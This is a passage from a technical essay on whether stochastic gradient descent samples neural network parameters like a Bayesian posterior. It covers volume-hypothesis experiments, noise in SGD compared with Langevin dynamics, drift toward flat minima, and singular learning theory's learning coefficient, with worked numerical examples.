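Guess and check is impractical with hundreds of examples, but physicists have methods for measuring volumes far too small to find by chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted molecular simulation methods to estimate how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The logarithm of this volume is the entropy in the title of their paper, *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026).

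Across four tasks, typical networks with a low training loss generally did better than networks trained with SGD. This advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the networks were wide enough. Peleg and Hein's results also shifted in SGD's favour as width increased.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile the two sets of results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They thought training set size might explain the difference, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues had used more. To test this, they used 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with all ten classes.

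Their networks had binary weights (+1 or −1). The base network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. If g were known, a random walk could visit each setting with probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q) and so spend equal time at every combination of accuracies, however rare. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g during such a walk. It starts with g = 1 everywhere and repeats the following steps.

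1. Flip a few weights at random, usually between three and nine, and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise undo it. The walk therefore tends to avoid combinations that currently seem common.
3. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718. Each visit makes the combination seem more common and discourages further visits.
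4. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly one.

Suppose one combination has a million times as many settings as another. At first the walk visits the first much more often, so its g rises faster. The visits even out only when its g is about a million times the other's, so the estimates end up in the right proportion.

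Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and exchanged settings between the walks. They considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy in a ten-point range around the most common value. The longest run still took almost four weeks. Among networks with no training errors, random sampling would most likely give the test accuracy with the highest g.

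They trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which makes small corrections to a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only that copy's sign in the network. The optimiser was Adam, so "SGD" in their results means Adam with small batches. The table gives SGD's lead over random sampling in percentage points of test accuracy.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
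|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead fell sharply between 30 and 300 examples in every case. Between 300 and 600, it fell in three cases and rose slightly in the other three. These later changes are hard to interpret because SGD's accuracy varied widely between runs. For example, the base network scored 78.3% ± 8 points on MNIST with 300 examples. When every step used the whole training set instead of a small batch, the lead for the deeper network on MNIST rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points.

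Percentage points can also make two methods look closer than they are, because their accuracies have less room to differ as both approach 100%. With whole-set training on MNIST, gradient descent's lead on the base network fell from 30.2 points at 30 examples to 13.5 at 600, while random sampling went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to 2.2 times as many. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

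Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow. This doesn't fully explain why Yang and colleagues generally found random sampling ahead of SGD. Pakman and colleagues still found random sampling behind in every case at 600 examples, and more data could shrink SGD's lead without putting SGD behind. The binary weights could also matter, because most networks have continuous ones. The effect of width is still unclear, because random sampling improved with width in Pakman and colleagues' experiments but not in Peleg and Hein's.

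### The volume around a trained network

Nobody can count all the parameter settings of a larger network that fit the training data, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of a region around one trained network in which its behaviour barely changes. They usually set the limit at an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 from the trained network's predictions. They choose random directions in parameter space and measure how far they can go in each before crossing the limit. If that distance is r and there are N parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N.

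The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. With only 1,000 parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 21,000 times as much. A few long directions can account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them, so the simple estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for this preference. They infer these directions from the gradient averages that Adam already keeps. They still don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

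For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that a random draw from its initial distribution would land in the region around the trained network is one in 10^360,000,000. In a separate experiment, the region around an image network trained to fit its training set while doing badly on certain other images was smaller than the region around a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But the extra training objective changed what SGD optimized, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary SGD reaches regions in proportion to their volume.

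Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. Gradient descent narrows the spread of parameters much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, which gives the wrong distribution within a region. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its prior volume. This weaker claim would be enough for P_SGD to match P_B if each region corresponds to one function.

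### Why a shrinking gap is ambiguous

If SGD and random sampling become equally accurate as the training set grows, they may be selecting in the same way from the networks that fit the data. Or the data may constrain those networks so tightly that different ways of selecting one give nearly the same test accuracy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that both methods are always right on inputs where all the fits agree, and that on the remaining inputs SGD is right 90% of the time and random sampling 50%. If the fits disagree on 40% of inputs, SGD's overall accuracy is 16 points higher. If more data reduce the disagreement to 2% of inputs, the gap falls to 0.8 points, even though the methods still differ by 40 points on the inputs where the fits disagree.

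In linear regression without noise, every method that fits the data gives the same answer once the training inputs span every direction. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves a similar result for networks with smooth activation functions, assuming noise-free numerical labels from a function that the network can compute exactly. Let d be the number of parameters and d* the dimension of the set of parameter settings that compute the true function. With d − d* + 1 examples, almost every setting that fits the data computes the true function. This holds for any method of sampling the fits that doesn't concentrate probability on a set of zero volume, so two such methods would both reach zero error even if they favored opposite kinds of fits.

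Class labels carry less information than exact numbers, so the theorem doesn't directly cover classifiers. But a bound from Buzaglo and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. They show that the share of fits with an error of at least ε falls exponentially with the number of examples n, in proportion to e^(−εn/6). If SGD makes no fit more than a million times as likely as the posterior does, then it is at most a million times as likely to choose a bad fit. For an error of 5%, about 1,700 more examples cancel this difference by lowering the bound by a factor of a million. SGD and random sampling could then both be at least 95% accurate while giving particular functions very different probabilities.

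The same ambiguity affects the tighter correlation that Mingard and colleagues found with larger training sets. Equal accuracy doesn't imply similar answers, because two networks that are each 90% accurate on a two-class task can disagree on up to 20% of test inputs. A difference in average accuracy is more informative because it rules out an exact match between the two distributions.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the methods on inputs where networks that fit the training data still disagree. They could identify these inputs with a first batch of posterior samples, compare how often new posterior samples and new SGD runs give each label, and repeat this with more training data. If SGD favors the same functions as the posterior, the label frequencies should match at every training set size. If the methods agree only because more data rule out more of the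 possible functions, such inputs should become rarer, but the label frequencies on them should continue to differ.

The Wang–Landau method could be used to estimate the posterior odds between two rules. Q, which counts correct test answers, could instead count how many separating inputs a network labels according to one rule rather than the other. For the counting and nesting rules, these inputs could be bracket strings that satisfy the first but not the second. The estimated volumes would give the posterior odds, which could then be compared with the share of SGD runs that follow each rule.

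Scherlis and Belrose also suggest measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour, and one could compare it with the prior volume of parameter settings that already have it. But detecting a tenfold difference in the odds between two behaviours would require the errors in the estimated ratios to be smaller than a factor of ten.

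## Gradient noise and the time training would need

Gradient descent can sample from a posterior if the right noise is added to every step and it runs for long enough. SGD is already noisy because it estimates the gradient from a batch of data, and some researchers have argued that this makes it an approximate Bayesian sampler. Whether it is one depends on how closely batch noise resembles the noise that exact sampling requires, and on how long the sampling takes.

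### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent on the whole training set, with weight decay and added random noise. In the form that Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, each step is

θ_new = θ_old − η[∇E(θ_old) + γθ_old] + √(2Tη) ξ

E is the sum of squared errors on the training examples, γ is the strength of weight decay, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance one for every parameter. The temperature T sets the amount of noise.

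The gradient pulls the parameters downhill and the noise spreads them out. With small steps and unlimited time, the two effects balance when the parameters have the probability density

p(θ) ∝ exp(−E(θ)/T) × exp(−γ‖θ‖²/(2T))

This density doesn't depend on where training started and has the form of a likelihood times a prior. If the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance σ², their likelihood is proportional to exp(−E/(2σ²)), which equals the first factor when T = 2σ². A Gaussian prior with variance s² for each parameter matches the second factor when γ = T/s². In a linear model, weight decay without noise brings every run to the same weights, and adding Langevin noise restores the posterior's spread.

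Engineers usually minimise the average loss L instead of the sum. If L is the average negative log-probability of the correct label, the likelihood of n examples is exp(−nL), so Langevin dynamics on L needs a temperature of 1/n to sample from the posterior, and this temperature falls as the training set grows. If the temperature instead stays at 0.01, the long-run density contains the factor exp(−100L), and the training set counts for as much as 100 examples would, whether it has a thousand or a million. If the weight decay is also fixed, the density stops concentrating as the training set grows, and the prior continues to influence it.

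### How batch noise differs

Suppose the gradients of single examples have variance c along some direction in parameter space. A batch of B examples then adds random movement of variance η²c/B to each SGD step. A Langevin step adds 2Tη, so along this direction SGD has an effective temperature of

T = ηc/(2B)

A larger learning rate or a smaller batch raises SGD's effective temperature, c. This temperature can vary with direction, parameter setting and time during training, whereas in Langevin dynamics it is constant across all three.

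Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what noise of unequal size does near a single minimum. They assume that the noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance C, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic. SGD with a constant learning rate then settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

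ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) C

A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The posterior near the same minimum has covariance A⁻¹/n.

If A and C have the same axes, SGD's variance in a direction with curvature a and noise variance c is ηc/(2Ba), and the posterior's is 1/(na). The two agree in every direction only if c is the same in every direction. Suppose a model has two parameters with noise variances of 4 and 1. By a formula from Mandt et al., the learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior is 0.8B/n. At that rate, SGD's variance is 1.6 times the posterior's for the first parameter and 0.4 times for the second.

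Under the same formula, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so with a fixed batch size it halves each time the training set doubles. This is again the requirement that the temperature fall as 1/n. Mandt and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of C⁻¹ gives the exact posterior. For a network with ten million parameters, that matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries. At a constant learning rate, adding Langevin noise to batch gradients doesn't solve the problem either, because the batch noise adds to the Langevin noise and makes the distribution too wide.

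Their predictions closely matched the spread of SGD's parameters in a linear regression on wine-quality data. The noise is far more uneven in neural networks. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured it in small image networks and found that the rank of its covariance matrix was 0.3% to 2% of the number of parameters, so almost all the noise lay in a small share of the directions.

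Chaudhari and Soatto assume that SGD has a single long-run distribution and write its density as exp(−Φ/T), where T is now η/(2B). Under a further condition on the motion, they prove that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally large in all directions. Otherwise SGD's most likely positions are not the minima of the loss, and the parameters tend to travel in closed loops. To look for these loops, they trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights' movements contained slow periodic components and stayed correlated over very long intervals. A slow drift along a nearly flat direction could also produce such correlations, so the evidence for loops is only suggestive.

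Gradient noise that varies with the parameters distorts the distribution of SGD's parameters even where the loss is flat. If the noise variance in a flat-bottomed valley is four times as large in the left half as in the right, the parameters leave the left half sooner, and SGD spends four fifths of its time in the right half. Under a uniform prior, the posterior gives each half a probability of one half.

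In Chaudhari and Soatto's networks, the sizes of the noise components barely changed between 20% of the way through training and the end, so this distortion may be small within a run. But the noise could have changed direction, and measurements along one run don't show whether two different solutions have equally noisy gradients.

Finally, the noise can disappear. With squared error, an example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on it. Once the network fits every example exactly, every batch gradient is zero and SGD stops. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that ordinary SGD stays at any such point, even one that generalises badly. Where training ends then depends on where it began, so SGD has no single long-run distribution, contrary to Chaudhari and Soatto's assumption.

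With cross-entropy, the noise shrinks more gradually as the network becomes confident of the correct labels. It persists when no network can predict every label with certainty, as in next-word prediction.

Recent theories of feature learning, including those of Göring et al. and Lavie et al., avoid these complications because they describe Langevin dynamics instead of SGD. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces similar networks.

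### Drift along zero-loss solutions

If noise persists after the network fits the training data, the parameters can keep moving without raising the loss much. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* by adding fresh noise to the training labels at every step.

To see how noise with no preferred direction can cause a steady drift, picture the zero-loss solutions as the floor of a valley. Let s be the position along the floor and z the distance from it, so that the loss nearby is about

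½ h(s) z²

where h(s) is the curvature across the valley. The slope along the valley is then ½h′(s)z². Noise makes z positive about as often as negative, but z² is never negative, so these pushes don't cancel. On average they move the parameters to where h is smaller and the valley is wider.

The typical size of z² is proportional to the learning rate η, and each step multiplies the gradient by η again, so the drift per step is proportional to η². Moving the parameters a substantial distance therefore takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

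Blanc et al. showed that, near any zero-loss solution, label noise acts as a penalty on the sum of ‖∇f(x_i)‖² over the training examples, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters. With squared error, this sum is proportional at zero loss to the trace of the Hessian, the total curvature over all directions. The result holds for any architecture but covers only very small movements of the parameters. Damian et al. extended it to longer training, with a penalty whose strength is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the whole path over about 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, in the limit of small η and for any noise covariance.

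Where the parameters end up depends on the kind of noise. Noise of equal size in all directions lowers the logarithm of the product of the curvatures, but it also keeps moving the parameters at random along the valley floor, so they never settle at the flattest point. Instead they spread along the floor and spend more time where the valley is wider, as expected under Langevin dynamics. Label noise has no component along the floor, so the parameters drift steadily towards lower total curvature and can come to rest at a single point.

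In the model with weights u₁² and u₂², this can depart far from the posterior. Suppose the second feature is always twice the first, and a typical input, (1, 2), has label 1. The model fits whenever u₁² + 2u₂² = 1, which is an ellipse. With half the squared error as the loss, the total curvature on the ellipse is 4u₁² + 16u₂², which is lowest where u₂ = 0. Label noise with a small learning rate therefore moves the weights from almost any start to (1, 0), where the output no longer depends on the second feature. If u₁ and u₂ have standard Gaussian priors, the posterior for noise-free labels spreads the first weight over the range from 0 to 1, with a mean of about 0.47.

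The posterior odds between two functions that fit the data depend on curvature only through the prior. Here, longer training makes SGD increasingly favour the flattest solution but leaves the posterior odds unchanged. It also removes the influence of the random starting point, even though the model has received no new data.

The drift can also change how much data a model needs. Li and colleagues analysed a linear model with d weights, each written as u² − v², where only κ of the true weights are nonzero. SGD with label noise can recover the true weights from almost any starting point, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent from a very large starting point behaves like a model with fixed features and needs a number of examples proportional to d. If ten of 10,000 weights are nonzero, κ ln d is about 92, so gradient descent needs roughly a hundred times as many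 examples, ignoring constant factors.

These results don't imply that ordinary SGD drifts for ever, because with clean labels and squared error the batch noise vanishes at zero loss and the drift stops. Li and his co-authors also assume that the zero-loss solutions form a smooth surface. For noise of equal size in all directions, Larsson (2026) drops this assumption in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* and finds a pull towards more degenerate parameters. He hasn't proved that the motion converges to the limit he describes.

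### Crossing between minima

Drift moves the parameters within one valley, but a posterior also assigns probabilities to separate valleys. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed that batch noise drives SGD towards minima with high Bayesian evidence. The evidence for a minimum is approximately

exp(−[cost + ½ Σ ln(λ_i/λ)])

The cost is the total loss plus the weight-decay penalty, the λ_i are the curvatures at the minimum, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If two minima have the same cost but one has 1/100 of the curvature in each of two directions, the flatter one has 100 times the evidence. In the long run, a Langevin sampler would spend 100 times as long near it.

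Smith and Le supported the proposal with an experiment on a small digit-recognition network. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and this best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate. The result fits the idea that noise balances low loss against low curvature. But drift within a single valley could also link noise to flatness, and the experiment didn't measure how often SGD ended in each minimum. They acknowledge that batch noise is uneven and changes with the parameters.

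SGD can visit minima in proportion to their evidence only if it can move between them. If the loss rises by b on the easiest route out of a minimum, Langevin dynamics at temperature T takes a time of order exp(b/T) to escape. Mandt and his co-authors trace this exponential dependence to a 1940 result by Kramers. For b = 1 and T = 0.01, that time is of order exp(100), or about 10⁴³.

Ignoring constant factors, a run of a million steps at this temperature could cross barriers up to about 0.14, and a run ten times longer would raise that limit by only 0.023. Drift is much faster than jumping between valleys. Li et al. cite an estimate that jumping takes about exp(1/η) steps, whereas the drift they study takes about 1/η². At a learning rate η of 0.01, jumping would take about exp(100) steps and drift about 10,000.

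SGD may cross barriers more easily early in training, when engineers often use larger learning rates and the noise is stronger. Lowering the learning rate later tends to trap the parameters in whichever valley they have reached. There may also be no barrier to cross. Researchers have found simple low-loss paths between the minima of large networks, and parameters could move along such a path without climbing. They would still need time to explore it, and finding a path between two minima doesn't establish that one exists between networks that follow different rules.

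### More data, less noise and more time

The concentration theorems let the number of examples, n, grow and assume exact conditioning at every n. To condition exactly, Langevin dynamics on the average loss needs a temperature of 1/n, which makes the time to cross a barrier of height b of order exp(nb). For a barrier of 0.01 in the average loss, this is about 22,000 with 1,000 examples and exp(100) with 10,000. Unless the barriers shrink as data accumulate, the posterior takes longer to reach with a larger training set. Keeping the temperature fixed avoids this growth, but then the long-run density doesn't concentrate.

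A similar conflict arises when one lets the noise go to zero to describe ordinary training. Lavie and colleagues note that the result can depend on the order of the limits. If time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero, the parameters can cross every barrier, and they follow the posterior. If the noise goes to zero first, training becomes gradient descent with weight decay, which can stay in a local minimum forever.

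Suppose two valleys are equally deep, but one has nine times the volume of the other, and half the starting points lead to each. If training time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero, the parameters are in the larger valley 90% of the time, however weak the noise, which matches the posterior odds of nine to one. If the noise goes to zero first, only half the runs end in the larger valley, however long they train.

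Lavie and colleagues tested their theory on a network with a single attention layer, the part of a Transformer that determines which earlier or later words to use. They trained it to copy the preceding symbol at each position in a 25-symbol sequence. With the standard form of attention, the posterior predicts that copying appears abruptly at around 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Adam matched this prediction closely, as did networks trained with Langevin dynamics. In a simplified form of attention, some Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss, and Lavie and colleagues excluded them from the comparison based only on their loss, not on whether they agreed with the theory.

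Removing the stuck runs is reasonable for a study of the best solution, but it also excludes one way training differs from the posterior. The Langevin runs started where Adam had stopped, so they don't show that Langevin dynamics would have found the right minimum from a random start in the time available.

Selecting runs by their loss works only when the wrong minimum fits the data worse. A digit reader and a perfect photograph reader could have the same training loss. If SGD reached them in proportions that differed from the posterior odds, removing high-loss runs would not correct the difference.

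## When many parameters give the same function

Two regions of parameter space can fit the training data equally well but differ in how precisely the parameters must be set to stay in each. This difference affects the posterior more as data accumulate. Classical large-sample theory does not account for this effect because it assumes a single best setting of the parameters.

### The bowl and the valley

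In the classical theory, the expected loss has one lowest point and rises from it in every direction. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct label over n examples, raising it by 1/n divides the likelihood by e, so most of the posterior lies within a small multiple of 1/n of the lowest loss. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the posterior shrinks to a region about 1/√n across and its shape approaches a Gaussian.

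This argument requires that different parameters give different predictions and that every small change in the parameters change the predictions. Neural networks violate both conditions. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. If all the weights out of a unit are zero, the weights into it can take any value without affecting the function. The best parameters therefore form curves and surfaces along which the loss is constant.

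The parameters of a network with an unused unit can vary in more ways without changing its function than those of a network that uses all its units. If every parameter setting had the same freedom, one could treat equivalent settings as one hypothesis, and the redundancy would be only a small nuisance. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explains that these differences between settings make singular learning theory interesting. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed the theory over the past two decades. It extends Bayesian large-sample theory to models whose best parameters need not be isolated points.

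### The learning coefficient

The theory measures the parameters' freedom by the volume of those with low excess loss. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, starts with a model that has one parameter w between −1 and 1 and an excess loss of w². The parameters with an excess loss of at most ε fill an interval of length 2√ε, so their volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2). With two parameters and an excess loss of a² + b², the parameters within the same bound fill a disc of area πε, which shrinks in proportion to ε¹.

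If the excess loss is instead a²b², it is zero wherever a or b is zero, so the best parameters form a cross. The good parameters form a band around the cross with an area of roughly √ε log(1/ε). For ε = 0.0001, they fill 5.6% of the square from −1 to 1, compared with 0.008% for a² + b².

In general, let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

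V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate solutions. The multiplicity m is a whole number that has a much smaller effect, and c is a constant. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If a model has ten parameters but its excess loss near a minimum is a sum of eight squares, the loss is constant along two directions and λ is 4 instead of 5.

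λ describes the cost of extra precision and not the size of a region. Cutting the tolerated loss tenfold cuts the volume of good parameters by a factor of about 10^λ. The prior probability of the region as a whole goes into the constant c.

### The free-energy formula

Bayesian statisticians score a model by the probability it gives to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior φ. Minus the logarithm of that probability is the free energy:

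F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

where L_n is the average loss on the n training examples. Watanabe proved that as n grows,

F_n = n L_n(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

where θ* is a best parameter. The λ log n term comes from the volume. The integral counts mainly parameters within about 1/n of the lowest loss, their prior probability is roughly n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. For a bowl, this term becomes the (d/2) log n penalty of the classical theory.

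The proof requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point, and mildly limits how much the log-likelihood can vary. The prior only has to be smooth and positive. ReLU networks don't have analytic losses, although smooth activation functions can approximate ReLU.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply the formula separately to different regions of one model's parameter space. A region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F_n), with F_n computed inside that region. Leaving out the log log n term, two regions A and B satisfy

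log posterior odds of A over B ≈ (λ_B − λ_A) log n − n (L_A − L_B) + constant

where L_A and L_B are the lowest losses in the two regions. The constant contains the regions' prior probabilities.

### A worse fit that wins for 48,500 examples

Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B, but A is much more degenerate, with a λ of 5 against 50. Ignoring the constant, the log-odds for A are

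45 log n − 0.01 n

A has a higher posterior probability than B until there are about 48,500 examples, and B has the higher probability after that. At 40,000 examples the odds for A are about 10³³ to one, and at 60,000 the odds for B are more than 10⁴⁵ to one. Near the crossing, every extra thousand examples multiplies the odds for B by almost 9,000, so the posterior shifts abruptly from A to B. These figures are based on expected losses, and chance variation in a real sample could easily move the switch by a few thousand examples.

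Up to 4,500 examples, more data raise the odds for A, although the best parameters in B predict the data better. The parameters in B need finer tuning, so each new example rules out a larger share of B than of A. At first, this loss outweighs the better predictions of the few parameters in B that remain.

If the prior made B a million times less probable, the switch would move only from about 48,500 examples to about 50,100. The influence of the prior's weights fades with more data, as the classical theorems lead one to expect, but the difference in λ delays the switch to the better-fitting region far longer than those weights do.

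### Equal fits

If the two regions have the same loss and λ is 5 in A and 6 in B, the log-odds for A are log n plus a constant, so the odds grow in proportion to n. They grow a hundredfold between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. Even if the prior favoured B by a million to one, A would become more probable after about a million examples.

This case assumes that the best parameters in both regions give the same probability to every training label. Equal average loss would not be enough, because chance differences between the two regions' errors grow like √n and would soon exceed log n.

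That assumption is compatible with the odds formula because the two results are about different things. Under the formula, two rules that never disagree about the training data keep their prior odds. The formula compares individual functions, and it is informative when each has a positive prior probability, as in Mingard and colleagues' setting, where a function is a list of yes-or-no labels.

When a network's outputs vary continuously, an exact function usually has a prior probability of zero, just as a random draw from a bell curve has no chance of being exactly 0.5. Only neighbourhoods have positive probability, and these contain near misses as well as exact fits. More data eliminate the near misses, and do so faster where λ is larger. With ten times as many examples, about 1/100,000 of the earlier volume remains in a region with a λ of 5, and about 1/1,000,000 in a region with a λ of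 6. The first region's share of the posterior therefore grows tenfold relative to the second's, even though the added data do not favour any exact fit over another.

In the experiment with stacked images, suppose that a perfect digit reader and a perfect photograph reader give every training label the same probability. If the parameters around the digit reader are more degenerate, adding stacked images will raise the posterior odds that the network reads digits, even though none of those images is evidence for digits over photographs. The odds rise because the added images favor networks whose outputs match the labels more exactly, and such networks are more common near the digit reader.

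So data can amplify the influence of one part of a prior while making another part negligible. The density φ affects only the constant, and any smooth, positive density gives the same λ. The geometry of the parameter-function map determines λ, whose effect on the choice between equally good fits grows with n. More data can therefore make a learner more confident in one of two equally good rules, and the architecture determines in advance which one it favors.

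### How much data the formula needs

The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, and the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. This one compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two hidden units. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the important solutions are regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the network ignores the sixth input, while in the hexagon it uses all six.

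| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The hexagon fits better but requires precise values for three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias. Each adds one half to λ. The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew posterior samples for ten datasets at each size and found the switch between 600 and 700 examples. Their method of sorting samples into polygons became unreliable below 400 examples, so they don't claim that the formula and the samples agree there.

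The agreement is good, but the network has only 18 parameters. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a blog post sympathetic to the wider approach, argues that large networks may never be trained on enough data for the formula to apply, even with exact Bayesian updating. In the worst case, the data required grows exponentially with a power of the number of parameters.

Another objection in the post is that the formula requires exact degeneracy. Suppose the loss rises along some direction by only 0.000001w². With 1,000 examples, the posterior is almost the same as if this direction were free. With a billion examples, it is an ordinary direction and adds one half to λ. If region A's lower λ in the case of equal fits came from two such directions, its odds would grow until there were about a million examples and then level off.

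Real weight matrices seem to have many such nearly free directions. The post considers splitting a trained network's weight matrix into a product of two smaller ones. In practice, the strengths of the matrix's components decrease gradually, and the formula gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. It would apply cleanly if some components had zero strength and the rest were clearly larger. A λ measured at a realistic sample size may still describe how much volume is left at that scale, but it need not be the constant in Watanabe's theorem, so the odds need not keep growing at the rate the measured λ implies.

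### SGD on the same toy model

These results concern the posterior, but Chen and colleagues also trained their autoencoder with SGD, mostly to see whether SGD passes through the same solutions. In one set of runs, they started near a square, a solution that uses only four of the arrows, and trained on 1,000 examples. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior given 100 examples.

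The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The level stretches matched the polygon solutions and their variants. Chen and colleagues estimated λ during training by running a noisy sampler around the current parameters and measuring how far the loss rose. The loss rises less where more of the surrounding parameters are nearly as good. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. The true λ cannot be negative, but the estimates sometimes were at very degenerate solutions. Chen and colleagues found that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

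SGD therefore moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to more precise ones, as the posterior does when the number of examples, n, grows. But SGD was training on a fixed dataset, so its movement had a different cause.

Chen and colleagues never saw SGD switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior had already made that switch at 1,000 examples. SGD runs that reached a pentagon therefore stayed at a solution where the posterior no longer concentrated. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by high barriers, or that the switch may be rare. They write that there is no necessary relation between transitions in SGD training and transitions in the posterior.

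"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a limited link between SGD and the posterior, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD switches between two solutions, the posterior also switches between them at some sample size. The paper's analysis supports this for all the observed SGD transitions except two, where it was inconclusive. Even if the hypothesis is true in general, it doesn't specify how often SGD makes a given switch, which is needed to compare P_SGD, the probability that SGD finds a given function, with P_B, that function's posterior probability.

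Murfet, who co-wrote the study, told Filan that inferring SGD's behaviour from the Bayesian theory is not yet rigorous. He treats the theory as a source of predictions to test. In later work on language models with about three million parameters, he and his colleagues divided training into four or five stages that were mostly invisible in the loss curve. He said it was still unclear whether such stages matter in very large models.

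### Two theories of how SGD moves

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to derive the link. They compare late training to a fluid seeping through porous rock, where the pores are regions of low loss. Ordinary random motion covers a distance proportional to the square root of time, but late in training the distance the parameters move grows more slowly than that. In their theory, the speed depends on λ and on how fast SGD can reach new parameters nearby.

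If λ is roughly constant in some region and SGD settles down there, its distribution within the region is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L_n(θ)/D)

where D is a diffusion coefficient that depends on λ. (This form sets one constant of the motion to one.) The expression equals the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD), so Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe SGD as sampling from a tempered posterior. But if D does not fall as the training set grows, it acts like a fixed temperature in Langevin dynamics, and the odds between two equally good regions need not keep growing with n as they do in the exact posterior.

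To test the theory, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and a Langevin sampler ended in each. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the sampler did. After they corrected for D, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

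The correction contains an adjustable length scale, chosen by comparing how well different values fitted the SGD results. The close match is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be, and it comes from one small task. The theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and does not cover Adam.

Larsson takes a more rigorous route but studies Langevin noise instead of SGD's batch noise. His simplest example has two parameters and the loss

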